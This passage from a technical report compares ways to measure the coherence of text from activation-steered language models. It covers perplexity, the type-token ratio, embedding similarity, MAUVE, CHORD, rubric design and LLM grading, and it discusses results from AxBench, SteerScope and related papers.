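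With these numbers, the ranking depends on where the evaluator cuts the answers off. At 40 tokens the loop has a perplexity of 4.6 and scores worse than the fluent answer. Their perplexities are equal at about 70 tokens, and by 1,000 tokens the loop's has fallen to 1.1. Two evaluators with different length limits could therefore rank the same two methods in opposite orders.

High probability under a language model was a poor sign of good writing even before models were steered. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020), Holtzman and colleagues showed that text chosen for its high probability tends to be bland and repetitive.

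A set of emotion-steering experiments shows what this does to a results table. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered nine small models towards emotions such as calm and happiness. The strength is a fraction of the length of the model's activations, and Jeong applied it at every layer. He then compared the perplexity of the output at a weak and a strong setting, and sorted the models into "surgical" (the text changes but stays coherent), "repetitive" and "explosive" (the text breaks down). These are six of the nine:

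| Model | Perplexity at 0.005 | Perplexity at 0.05 | Jeong's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.8 | 52.1 | Surgical |
| Gemma-2 2B, base | 29.8 | 5.0 | Surgical |
| Gemma-2 2B, instruction-tuned | 47.5 | 41.4 | Surgical |
| Gemma-3 1B, base | 39.8 | 25.1 | Repetitive |
| Gemma-3 1B, instruction-tuned | 60.5 | 19.6 | Repetitive |
| Llama-3.2 3B, base | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | Explosive |

Perplexity identifies the explosive case but can't separate the "surgical" models from the "repetitive" ones. The largest proportional fall in the table (83%) was in a model labeled "surgical", while the perplexity of the two "repetitive" models fell by 37% and 68%. Jeong explains in a footnote that the values in the Gemma-3 rows are low because repeated tokens are easy for a language model to predict.

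The labels for the three groups must rest on something other than the perplexity ratio, although the paper presents them as if the ratio defined them. Jeong inspected the texts by hand and ran an emotion classifier on them. The classifier may well accept "contentment contentment" as a happy text, so it is little help in judging coherence. A repetition loop would also produce a fall in perplexity from 29.8 to 5.0, so the "surgical" label for that model should be rechecked. Jeong suggests that the smaller fall in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 may mean that steering improved its coherence, but lower perplexity alone shows only that the text became more predictable.

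An evaluator can learn more from the surprisal of each token than from the average. A run of 50 tokens with almost no surprisal is unusual in ordinary prose and typical of a loop, so it is a good reason to read the answer. Famous quotations and legal boilerplate also produce such runs.

### Why good text can score badly

Fluent text can also have high perplexity. Macocco and colleagues fine-tuned a model on sentences about socks and prompted it to describe a sound. The output was "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer", which they cite as fluent text whose originality raises its perplexity. Short texts also get higher perplexity because the scoring model has little context from which to predict each word. In their examples, the question "What is the sound of the carrot?" has a perplexity of 50.3, compared with 4.3 for "Carrots are carrot" repeated six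 times.

This biases comparisons between methods. A method that makes a model brief and inventive will score worse than one that makes it long-winded and plain, even if readers would find both equally fluent.

Surprisal can also depend more on whether a text is true than on whether it is coherent. Researchers who had trained steering vectors on single examples studied how Gemma-2-2B-it recovers from planted errors. When they began its answer with the claim that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician, the model continued with "Just kidding!" and described the physicist. Steering removed the "Just kidding!", but the model still switched to the true facts, now without warning. To measure how abnormal this text was, the researchers gave the base model (the version before instruction tuning) a series of normal, factual answers as context and computed its surprisal on several kinds of text.

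Consistent fiction had by far the highest surprisal. Text that jumped from fiction to fact came out much closer to ordinary true answers.

Most readers would call the text with the jump less coherent, since it contradicts itself halfway. The consistent fiction probably scored worse because sentence after sentence conflicts with what the base model has learned, while the other text is surprising only up to the jump and around it. The context of true answers probably widened the gap. If an evaluator steers a model towards hallucination or storytelling, the measure would therefore give the worst score to the output that does exactly what the evaluator intended.

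### Graded coherence against perplexity, MMLU and IFEval

Izawa and colleagues compared an LLM grader's coherence scores with the checks that steering papers usually report. They used two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser". They applied each steering vector at one layer, adding it to amplify the persona or subtracting it to suppress the persona. For each persona, they generated 200 answers, covering 20 questions under each of ten system prompts, and repeated the whole run five times.

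At the same steering strengths, they measured perplexity under the unsteered model and ran two benchmarks, MMLU and IFEval. MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing a minimum number of words.

| Check | What happened as steering grew stronger |
|---|---|
| Graded coherence | Fell in both directions, sooner and more steeply when amplifying a persona |
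| MMLU | Moved by at most 0.5% for every persona except hallucination |
| Perplexity, Qwen | Worsened about equally in both directions |
| Perplexity, Llama | Rose markedly when amplifying, roughly in step with the loss of coherence |
| IFEval | Declined modestly, and only at strengths where coherence had already collapsed |

The clearest result is from MMLU, where scores did not change at strengths where the text had already broken down, as in the recycling answers. A multiple-choice question needs only one letter, and the probability of the correct letter can fall a good deal without changing the model's choice. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the nearest rival rises to 0.3, the accuracy is the same as before. A small risk of going wrong at each token also can't build up in a one-letter answer as it does in a long one.

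The exception for hallucination makes sense, because a vector that makes a model invent facts should lower its MMLU accuracy. But this means the drop in accuracy partly measures how strongly the model expresses the concept.

IFEval requires the model to write, which is presumably why steering changed its scores at all. But bad text can easily satisfy many of its instructions. A text that says only "like" over and over passes a test for minimum length, and a model that keeps repeating a keyword passes a test for using it three times.

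Perplexity followed the loss of coherence fairly well in Llama but had no clear correlation with coherence in Qwen. The paper's summary reports only the lack of a clear correlation, so the evidence against perplexity is more mixed than the summary suggests. Someone who tested only Llama might have concluded that perplexity works. The comparison is based on plotted curves, so the strength of the relationship in either model remains unclear.

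A difference in how tokens were chosen may exaggerate the gap between coherence and benchmark scores. Izawa and colleagues sampled the graded answers at temperature 1.0, where the model sometimes picks unlikely tokens, but ran MMLU and IFEval with the most probable token at every step. Sampling gives a text more chances to become incoherent. A fairer test would grade answers produced with the same settings as the benchmarks. Coherence fell so far that this probably would not close the gap, but it might change the point at which the collapse begins.

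The choice of check can change which intervention looks best. Izawa and colleagues also tried steering only three attention heads, small components within one layer, instead of the layer's full activations. This gave the best trade-off between persona control and graded coherence in 20 of 24 comparisons. When they amplified the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, head steering also had the best perplexity, but steering the full activations sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less. An evaluator who used only those benchmarks could have chosen to steer the full activations, even though this damages the text more.

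MMLU is still worth running if a steered assistant has to answer factual questions, because it can reveal a loss of knowledge that a coherence grader may overlook. But a stable MMLU score isn't evidence that the model can still write coherent paragraphs.

### Counting words

If loops are the main failure, an evaluator can count repetitions directly. The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. When Macocco and colleagues steered a model towards carrots, it repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Two copies of that sentence contain 6 different words out of 20, a ratio of 0.30. The line about the sock has 12 different words out of 13, a ratio of 0.92.

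Macocco and colleagues tested this and other measures that take little compute on four base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They tried to make each model write about each of 60 concepts by prompting, by fine-tuning and by three kinds of steering, and generated 1,000 short texts for each combination. A larger model, OLMo2-32B, graded every text 0, 1 or 2 for concept expression, fluency and instruction following, and the researchers checked a sample of its grades against their own. They ran a separate test on removing toxicity.

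They then computed Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings: 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order.

| Cheap measure | Graded quality | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Fluency | 0 |
| Type-token ratio | Fluency | 0.81 |
| Similarity of text to concept name | Concept expression | 0.97 |
| Similarity of text to prompt | Instruction following | 0.83 |
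| Share of texts that a classifier finds harmless | Absence of toxicity | 0.96 |

These figures are impressive for measures that take almost no compute. However, perplexity scored zero even with an outside scorer, whereas Izawa and colleagues used the unsteered model, so changing the scorer evidently doesn't solve the problem.

The 0.81 correlation was calculated from 48 averages, one for each pair of model and method, rather than from individual texts. Steering hardly worked on the instruction-tuned models, whose fluency stayed near the maximum, while the base models often repeated themselves when steering succeeded. A measure that separates those two groups will correlate highly with fluency even if it barely tracks differences within them. The grading prompt also gives "repetitive" text as an example of the lowest fluency score, so some of the agreement comes from the prompt itself.

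The ratio tends to fall as texts get longer, because longer texts reuse more words. A one-word answer has a ratio of 1. Macocco and colleagues limited their texts to 100 tokens and found that the relative results hardly changed at 300. Evaluators should still compare the first 100 words of each answer, or average the ratio over windows of equal size, when their methods produce answers of very different lengths.

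Another popular count, unigram entropy, measures how evenly a text uses its vocabulary, but it is poor at detecting repeated passages. If a model writes a whole answer twice, each word's share of the total stays the same, so the entropy doesn't change, while the type-token ratio falls by half.

Evaluators should report the generation settings with any repetition count. Ardoin and colleagues used a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, when generating their steered text. Macocco and colleagues used none. A penalty can suppress visible loops without repairing any damage steering did to the model, so a good ratio under a penalty is weaker evidence of coherence.

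Perplexity and the type-token ratio are more useful together because each detects a failure that the other misses. Repetitive loops have low perplexity but also a low type-token ratio, while strings of unrelated words have a high ratio but very high perplexity. Fluent text that ignores the prompt or contradicts itself can score well on both.

### Measuring meaning with embeddings

The two similarity measures in the table use Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. Concept similarity compares the output with the name of the concept, and instruction similarity compares it with the prompt.

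Instruction similarity is a quick check on relevance, which perplexity and word counts don't measure. When a model steered towards skating was asked to narrate a conflict, it wrote about a sport played in pairs, and the response scored 0.04. A paragraph on the printing press, in reply to a request for an innovation, scored 0.49.

High similarity values are harder to interpret. When a model replied to "Tell a secret" with "I don't have secrets to share", the similarity was high because the refusal repeated the prompt's key word, while a good story might contain no words related to "tell a story".

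The measure is noisy for individual texts. Texts that the grader gave a 1 for instruction following had an average similarity of 0.34 (standard deviation 0.19), and those it gave a 2 averaged 0.50 (standard deviation 0.17). The groups overlap so much that it is hard to infer an answer's grade from its similarity score. Averaging over thousands of texts reduces the noise, which is how the correlation can be 0.83 despite the overlap.

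Macocco and colleagues list five outputs with their perplexity and their similarity to "carrot". The last column adds each output's type-token ratio, calculated ignoring capitalization.

| Output | Perplexity | Concept similarity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factual sentence about London | 14.4 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit | 17.5 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.2 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
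| "Carrots are carrot", six times | 4.3 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.3 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The loop has a higher concept similarity than the useful sentences about carrots. This is reasonable if the measure only has to detect the concept, but selecting outputs for high concept similarity tends to favor repetition.

A trained quality classifier is another option that takes little compute. Ardoin and colleagues used one to choose their steering settings. They report that it gives lower scores to text with markdown formatting, whatever the content, and that degraded text could in theory still score well. They argue that the difference in scores between steered and unsteered outputs is still valid because formatting stays the same across both. This holds for their random vectors if those vectors don't change formatting, but it would fail for the persona steering of Izawa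 and colleagues, which sometimes removed line breaks and put whole words in capitals.

### Would the correlations survive optimisation?

Macocco and colleagues suggest that steering methods might improve if they also maximised the type-token ratio. They did not test this, and their own results give reasons to doubt it.

The correlation of 0.81 comes from texts that nobody had selected for a high ratio. Low fluency in those texts mostly meant repetition, so the ratio captured most of the faults that lowered the grader's scores. If an optimiser penalises repetition, the remaining failures will be of other kinds. Switching into Turkish, word fragments, rare synonyms and abrupt changes of subject all introduce new words and raise the ratio. Macocco and colleagues raise a milder version of this concern, asking whether the ratio would still be sensitive enough for future methods that do subtler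 damage.

Combining measures can still favor an output that doesn't answer the prompt. Suppose we search for outputs with a high type-token ratio, a high similarity to "carrot" and a high similarity to the prompt "Describe a sound". The output "What is the sound of the carrot?" has a ratio of 0.86 and the highest concept similarity of the five outputs, and it probably resembles the prompt because it contains the word "sound". However, it doesn't describe a sound. Filtering by perplexity would remove it, but would also remove the line about the sock.

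Liu and colleagues cite three 2026 papers, including Franca and Tong's *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, as evidence that optimising perplexity, unigram entropy and similar metrics need not improve the text overall. It is safer to use these metrics to discard settings with a very low type-token ratio or a very high perplexity, then choose among the rest with a score not used in the filtering.

### Comparing whole sets of texts

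Other metrics compare a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. The best known is MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021. It embeds all the texts, groups the embeddings into clusters and uses KL divergence to compare how the human and machine texts are distributed across them. The score falls if, for example, a cluster holds 30% of the machine texts but only 2% of the human ones. A repetitive text with misleadingly low perplexity should land in a cluster with few human texts.

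The types of damage such a measure can detect depend on the quality of the embedding. Liu and colleagues damaged 500 human passages in nine ways, from shuffling words to inserting contradictions, and made harmless paraphrases as a control. Using measures that included their own, CHORD, they then calculated how far each altered set was from a reference set of human text, in units of the variation between two samples of human text. A measure has detected a type of damage only if its value is clearly higher for the damaged text than for the paraphrases.

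| Change to the passages | Perplexity | Unigram entropy | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with ELECTRA | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 1.1 | 0.6 | 27.6 | 2.6 | 84.3 |
| Topic drift | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.9 | 2.4 | 79.7 |
| Shuffled words | 46.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 72.5 | 740 |
| Repeated sentences | 62.4 | 0.9 | 56.5 | 89.7 | 857 |
| Harmless paraphrase | 1.4 | 2.6 | 27.3 | 2.5 | 6.0 |

With GPT-2 embeddings, MAUVE scores changed as much for a paraphrase as for a contradiction, and hardly changed for shuffled words. With embeddings from ELECTRA, another language model, MAUVE detected the shuffling but still missed the contradictions. Perplexity did well on repeated sentences here because the scores measure distance from human text, so a fall in perplexity should count as much as a rise.

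Aiming for the perplexity of human text instead of the lowest value doesn't ensure coherence either. Liu and colleagues also scored text from LangFlow, a small experimental model that, unlike the others in this report, doesn't write from left to right. Its perplexity was 18.98, close to the 18.94 of human text, but its output had frequent topic shifts, repetition and broken transitions.

CHORD gets its embeddings from a large model, Qwen3.5-27B. It places each passage in a prompt that asks for the coherence and ordering of its ideas in one word. The model never writes the word. CHORD records the activations at the last token of the prompt, which should hold a summary of the passage with coherence in view, and compares the generated set G with the human reference set R:

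distance = S(G, G) + S(R, R) − 2 · S(G, R)

S is the average similarity over all pairs of texts from the two sets. The similarity of a pair is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between their activations and σ is a scale constant. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each set and 0.5 between the sets, the distance between the sets is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the two sets are alike, all three averages are equal and this distance is 0.

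CHORD detected all nine kinds of damage, including contradictions, which every measure in the table that needs less compute missed. It did less well when the embeddings came from smaller models. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it missed some of the subtler faults. Liu and colleagues also trained compact versions, the smallest of which processed 500 texts in 4.4 seconds and still detected all nine kinds of damage.

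They compared the measures with human rankings of eight GPT-2 settings, which differ in model size and decoding method. On whether the text makes sense, the Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.98 for CHORD, 0.93 for MAUVE with ELECTRA and 0.88 for perplexity. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of eight lowers a perfect correlation to 0.98, so these gaps amount to a few swaps. The 0.88 for perplexity looks odd beside the 0 that Macocco and colleagues found. Perhaps few of these GPT-2 texts were loops, in which case more predictable text would usually have been better.

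A suitable reference set is hard to find for steered output. The main experiments of Liu and colleagues use general human text and no steered output. If the reference is ordinary web text, the output of a model successfully steered to talk about carrots will be far from it, and the distance again reflects both the intended change and any damage. A proper reference would be human writing with the same trait, in reply to the same prompts. Macocco and colleagues avoided measures that need a reference set because, for every concept, someone would have to write texts covering all the contexts and styles in which the model might legitimately mention it. Hardly any natural text exists for a persona such as "loser" or a fixation on the Golden Gate Bridge.

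One measure compared how often the steered and unsteered models' outputs used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. A large difference often indicated broken text that only repeated the concept. But an intended change of style, for example from narrative to description, would also produce a large difference.

A more promising substitute is text from the unsteered model with a system prompt that asks for the trait, which Herbster and colleagues also used for cross-entropy. The distance would then be small if steering and prompting produce similar text. An evaluator would need two sets of prompted answers and would compare them with each other to measure how large a distance arises by chance. A set-level score also doesn't identify the bad answers, so after a high score the evaluator would still have to read or grade the answers one by one.

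## Setting up a graded test: prompts, rubric, scale and comparisons

An evaluator has to grade answers one at a time to find out which ones steering has broken. The evaluator first chooses prompts, then generates answers from the steered model and several comparison models, and finally grades every answer against a written rubric. The order matters because a better grader can't make up for poorly chosen prompts.

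### Prompts that leave room for the concept

If a prompt already invites the concept, the unsteered model will show it too, and steering has nothing to add. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) steered Llama models towards 14 behaviours as they answered MMLU exam questions. Without steering, the models already scored 4.9 out of 5 for professionalism, because exam questions call for formal answers, but only 1.0 for humour. An evaluator who tested only professionalism could easily judge a vector harmless without noticing that it had no useful effect.

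A simple screen is to generate unsteered answers to the candidate prompts, grade them for the concept, and drop prompts whose answers score high. This should happen before anyone sees steered answers, so that the results can't influence the choice of prompts. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, avoid most of the problem by picking prompts at random, since a random request seldom has much to do with a given concept. For each of 500 concepts, they drew ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday chatbot requests.

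Herbster and colleagues used system prompts that push the model away from the trait. When the system prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to hide its mistakes, the unsteered model scored 24 out of 100 for honesty, compared with 93 when the prompt told it to be honest. The low starting score leaves plenty of room for steering to show an effect. However, this setup tests whether steering can overcome an opposing prompt, which may require stronger steering than adding honesty to a neutral conversation.

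The prompts used to choose a steering strength should be different from those used in the final test. Otherwise the chosen strength will partly reflect luck on the prompts used to choose it, and the reported score will be too high. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues split each set of ten instructions in half.

### Answers long enough to fail

A loop can lower the score only if it starts before the output reaches its token limit. If a steered model has a 0.1% chance of falling into a loop at each token, 12% of its answers will have fallen into one by 128 tokens, the limit in AxBench, and 64% by 1,024 tokens, the limit that Herbster and colleagues used. A test with the shorter limit could therefore rate this model as mostly coherent.

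Long answers can be a warning sign. When Herbster and colleagues steered towards compassion by adding a fixed vector, the average answer grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths. The limit was 1,024, so nearly all of those answers must have come close to it. Loops would produce this, but so would long-windedness, so someone has to read a few of the answers to tell which it is. The share of answers that reach the limit is also easy to report. The same team computed cross-entropy on only the first 50 tokens to make answers of different lengths comparable, but this would miss a loop that begins later.

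A length limit also leaves many answers unfinished. The AxBench fluency grader is instructed to ignore completeness. Without such an instruction, a grader may mark down answers that stop mid-sentence, which would most affect methods that produce long-winded answers.

The next choice is how to spend the budget. Suppose coherence scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 points, and between repeated answers to the same prompt by another 15. With 100 answers in total, the standard error of the average is

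- 100 prompts, one answer each: √(225/100 + 225/100) = 2.1 points
- 20 prompts, five answers each: √(225/20 + 225/100) = 3.7 points

Using more prompts gives a more reliable average. But with only one answer per prompt, the evaluator can't tell a prompt that always breaks the model from one that broke it once by chance. Three to five answers per prompt, on as many prompts as the budget allows, is a reasonable compromise. When calculating a confidence interval, the evaluator should treat all the answers to one prompt as a group, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

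### The unsteered model, a prompted model and a random vector

The unsteered model's score provides the baseline, which is rarely full marks. Sprejer and colleagues found that unsteered Llama 8B averaged 4.6 out of 5 for coherence, so a steered version averaging 4.5 would have lost very little.

There may be more than one sensible unsteered baseline, and the results should include a comparison with each. In the compassion test of Herbster and colleagues, the unsteered model scored 94 for coherence with a kind system prompt and 88 with a cold one. With the fixed vector applied under the cold prompt, it scored 87. That is only one point lower than without steering under the same prompt, but the cold answers may have scored low simply because they dismissed the user's question, in which case the one-point gap understates the damage. The steered model also scored seven points below the unsteered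 model with the kind prompt, whose behaviour steering was supposed to recover.

Comparing steering with prompting an unsteered model for the same concept shows whether steering is worthwhile only if the prompt is good. A steering method that beats a weak prompt might still lose to a better one. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduced SteerScope, a test suite with two prompted baselines. One uses a tailored prompt that a language model writes for each concept, and the other uses a fixed instruction to bring in the concept even if the result "does not make sense". On Gemma-2-2B, the tailored prompts raised concept expression by 0.96 points out of 2 and lowered relevance by 0.11 points. The fixed instruction raised concept expression by 0.77 and lowered relevance by 0.30.

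A random vector of the same length as the steering vector shows how much damage comes from length alone. If the random vector garbles the text just as badly, the real vector's direction isn't the cause. Its outputs also show how often the grader finds the concept when nobody steered toward it. SteerScope made its random vectors by shuffling the labels on the training examples before taking the difference of means. The two shuffled groups have nearly equal averages, so their difference is small and the evaluator has to rescale it to the length of the real vector. Several random vectors are better than one, because a single one might be unusually harmful or harmless.

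Another control is to subtract the steering vector instead of adding it, which keeps the size of the perturbation the same. In SteerScope, weak steering sometimes slightly improved MMLU scores on Gemma-2-2B. The gains disappeared or became losses when the researchers reversed the direction, so they were not an effect of just any small perturbation.

### AxBench's three scales

Wu and colleagues grade every answer three times, each time on a scale from 0 to 2. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* uses the same approach and prints the full grading prompts. In each case the grader writes a short explanation before giving its rating.

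| Scale | What the grader sees | What it has to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | The name of the concept and the answer | Grammar, logic and fluency |
| Relevance | The instruction and the answer | Grammar, coherence and how informative the answer is |
| Fluency | The answer only | Completeness, relevance, coherence with any wider context and how informative the answer is |

The relevance and fluency prompts don't mention the concept, so the graders can't favour or penalise it by name, but they also have no indication that it was intended. If a recycling guide includes a joke about the Eiffel Tower, the relevance grader has to judge whether to lower the score for a stray remark about Paris.

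A response counts as relevant here if it shares the prompt's topic. A history of recycling would score 2 in reply to "How do I recycle household items?", even if it contained no advice. The fluency grader comes closest to checking for self-contradiction, but its instructions cover awkward transitions and grammar, not logic.

With only three grades, a clumsy phrase or two may not change the score. The benchmark compensates by grading 2,500 test answers per method (five for each of 500 concepts), enough to detect small differences in the average. Scores for a single concept are much rougher, since an average of five whole numbers moves in steps of 0.2.

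Wu and colleagues combine the three grades with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any grade is zero. Prompting averaged 0.89 out of 2, and the difference-of-means vector averaged 0.24.

### The 0 to 100 coherence scale

The other common choice is a single coherence score from 0 to 100, as in *Persona Vectors*. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) includes a very similar grading prompt. The grader receives the question and the answer, but not the trait the steering was meant to produce. It has to judge coherence alone, "treating this as independent of other traits".

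That prompt describes three points on the scale. A score of 0 is for text that isn't valid English, 50 is for an answer that rambles or seems a bit confused, and 100 is for one that shows a clear understanding of the question with no sign of confusion. The prompt doesn't define what separates 80 from 90, so that is left to the grader. The prompt in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes only the two ends of the scale, which leaves more to the grader.

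*Persona Vectors in Games* also tells the grader not to judge whether an answer is "correct or logical". This makes it hard to predict how the grader will score an answer that contradicts itself, because a contradiction is both a sign of confusion, which lowers the score, and a failure of logic, which the grader should ignore. In the "loser" example from Izawa and colleagues, the grader did take off a lot of marks.

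More detailed descriptions can also cause problems. Sprejer and colleagues wrote a paragraph for each point of a 1 to 5 scale, which they adapted from a scale for people taking a writing test. The lowest grade is for test-takers who don't respond in good faith, such as by writing random letters or reciting a memorised text on another topic. A fluent but off-topic essay about the Eiffel Tower and a string of gibberish could therefore both score 1, and the average wouldn't show which of these a steering method produces.

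### A short rubric and four answers

The rubric below covers the four questions from the start of this report. Each line is a separate request to the grader.

- **Fluency** (show the answer only). 2: reads like careful writing. 1: readable, with several slips or needless repetition. 0: hard to read, or stuck on the same words.
- **Relevance** (show the question and the answer). 2: does what the question asked, even if it brings in other things. 1: touches on the subject without doing what was asked. 0: has nothing to do with the question.
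- **Sense** (show the question and the answer). 2: the statements fit together. 1: one statement clashes with another, but the main point survives. 0: no main point survives. Don't check facts against the outside world.
- **Concept** (show the concept and the answer). 2: plainly present. 1: faint or doubtful. 0: absent.

The requests for fluency, relevance and sense also include this note: "The writer may have an unusual tone or a favourite subject. Take nothing off for that alone. Ignore an ending that stops mid-sentence."

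Suppose the steering aims at the Eiffel Tower and the question is how to recycle household items. Here are four invented answers:

- Good: "Rinse bottles and tins before they go in the yellow bin. Flatten your cardboard too, or the pile will soon rival the Eiffel Tower."
- Off topic: "The Eiffel Tower has three levels for visitors. The lifts are busiest in July, so book early."
- Looping: "Rinse the bottles at the Eiffel Tower, the Eiffel Tower, the Eiffel Tower, the Eiffel Tower, the"
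- Contradictory: "Put all your glass in the yellow bin, beside your model of the Eiffel Tower. The yellow bin is for paper, and glass must never go in it."

| Answer | Concept | Fluency | Relevance | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Off topic | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Looping | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Contradictory | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

These grades follow the wording, but a real grader may give different ones. The contradictory answer would probably get full marks on all three AxBench scales, even though a reader trying to follow it wouldn't know what to do with the bottle. An evaluator who measured only concept, fluency and sense would give the off-topic answer full marks.

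The good answer is the best test of the note about favourite subjects. If the grader gives it 1 for relevance because of the joke, every steering method will lose marks when it works. Trying the rubric on a dozen or so handmade answers like these, with known faults, before a full run can show which lines the grader misreads and need rewriting.

### Separate scores or one verdict

Requesting the four scores separately costs more than requesting them together, but it prevents one judgment from influencing another. In a combined request, a charming reference to Paris may raise or lower the grammar score. Separate requests also let the evaluator leave out information that the grader doesn't need, such as the question when it scores fluency.

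Herbster and colleagues used both approaches. GPT-oss-120B first gave each answer separate scores for the trait and for coherence. The same model then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and picked the better one, considering trait and coherence together. For each steering method, the contestants were several steering strengths and two unsteered baselines, one with the good system prompt and one with the bad. The researchers randomised the order within each pair and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that A beats B is

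P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 200 points gives 76%.

The two approaches put the steering strengths in much the same order, which suggests that the order wasn't an accident of the 0 to 100 scale. The agreement is weaker support for the coherence scores themselves, because the same model did both gradings and may have repeated its mistakes. The pairwise verdict also mixed coherence with honesty. If one answer is honest but clumsy and the other is smooth but evasive, the winner depends on how much weight the grader gives honesty. To check a coherence score, an evaluator should ask the grader only which answer is more coherent and leave the trait out.

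Pairwise comparison is good at finding small differences between answers that would both score around 90. It can't show whether the winning answer is any good, because one of two garbled answers still has to win. Including the unsteered model solves this by giving the ratings a fixed reference point. Another drawback is the number of comparisons. Seven conditions make 21 pairs, so 40 prompts need 840 comparisons, whereas scoring the answers one at a time needs 280 grades per quality.

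A paper's "win rate" may not come from comparing outputs directly, so it helps to check how it was calculated. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues score two methods separately on each concept and count how often one scores higher.

### Grader temperature and missing grades

Wu and colleagues ran their grader at temperature 1.0, as did Herbster and colleagues. SteerScope used the same grader model as AxBench, GPT-4o-mini, but at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token.

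Temperature 0 makes grades easier to reproduce, but it can hide the grader's uncertainty. Suppose a grader would give a borderline answer a 1 with 60% probability and a 2 with 40%. At temperature 0 it gives a 1 every time. At temperature 1 its grades average 1.4, which describes the answer better. Each individual grade is then less reliable, but over 100 such answers the noise in the average is only about 0.05 points. Temperature 1 is therefore better for comparing averages, and temperature 0 is better for finding individual bad answers. Grading a small sample twice shows how much the scores vary between runs at either temperature.

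Some answers will not receive a trait grade. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, the trait grader returns "REFUSAL" instead of a number if the steered model declined to continue the text. The coherence grader has no such option, and a polite refusal is coherent. If the evaluator averages the numbers, refusals count towards coherence but not towards the trait, so a method that makes the model refuse half the time could look effective and seem not to damage coherence.

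The grader may also refuse, for example when a model steered towards cruelty writes something vile, or it may return text with no number. Grades are most likely to be missing where steering had the strongest effect, so they aren't missing at random. Suppose 80 of 100 answers have an average coherence of 85 on a 0–100 scale and the other 20 have no grade. The true average could be anywhere from 68 to 88. An evaluator should report how many grades are missing for each method, separate the model's refusals from the grader's, and read the ungraded answers.

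### Auto Steer against prompting

Sprejer and colleagues compared Auto Steer with an unsteered model, a prompted model, and a combination of prompting and steering. Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire, turns a plain request such as "be funny" into a steering intervention. It generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the sparse autoencoder features that differ between them, and sets those features to new values. The test used 171 questions, three from each MMLU subject, and GPT-4o-mini graded the behaviour and the coherence from 1 to 5.

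| Model | Measure | Unsteered | Prompted | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| | Coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| | Correct answers | 64% | 66% | 46% | 53% |
| Llama 70B | Behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| | Coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| | Correct answers | 86% | 87% | 73% | 79% |

Auto Steer did serious damage, especially to the smaller model. When it steered Llama 8B towards humour, coherence fell to 1.4 and only 32% of the model's answers were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

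MMLU scores barely changed when Izawa and colleagues steered their models. Sprejer and colleagues' results may differ partly because they had the models write out their reasoning before choosing an answer, so incoherent text could lead to a wrong choice. They also counted an answer as wrong if the model failed to mark its choice in the required format, which happened mostly in incoherent answers. Coherence and correctness had a correlation of about 0.3 across all the answers.

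The table makes the case for prompting look stronger than it is. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance, but it raised the behaviour score by only 0.20 points on the smaller model and 0.02 on the larger one. An intervention that changes almost nothing is bound to preserve coherence. Behaviours that the questions already invited, such as "professional", also pull the average effect towards zero. The researchers ran Auto Steer only at its default strength, and a weaker setting might have matched the effect of prompting with much less damage.

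### SteerScope and the other side effects

SteerScope covers far more methods and varies their strength. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* tests 23 methods on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. Nineteen change activations, two are the prompted baselines, and two retrain the model's weights. For each method and strength, it measures concept expression and eleven side effects, including relevance, fluency, exam accuracy, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. It then averages the eleven side effects, each expressed as a share of its scale.

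No activation method achieved higher concept expression than tailored prompting without also causing more side effects. A-PSR, which adds a learned vector at every layer and varies its strength from token to token, came closest. It beat prompting on AxBench's combined score, so a test using only that score would have ranked it first. It raised concept expression by 1.2 points on the smaller model and 1.3 on the larger one, but the eleven side effects worsened by an average of 11% and 12% of their scales, respectively.

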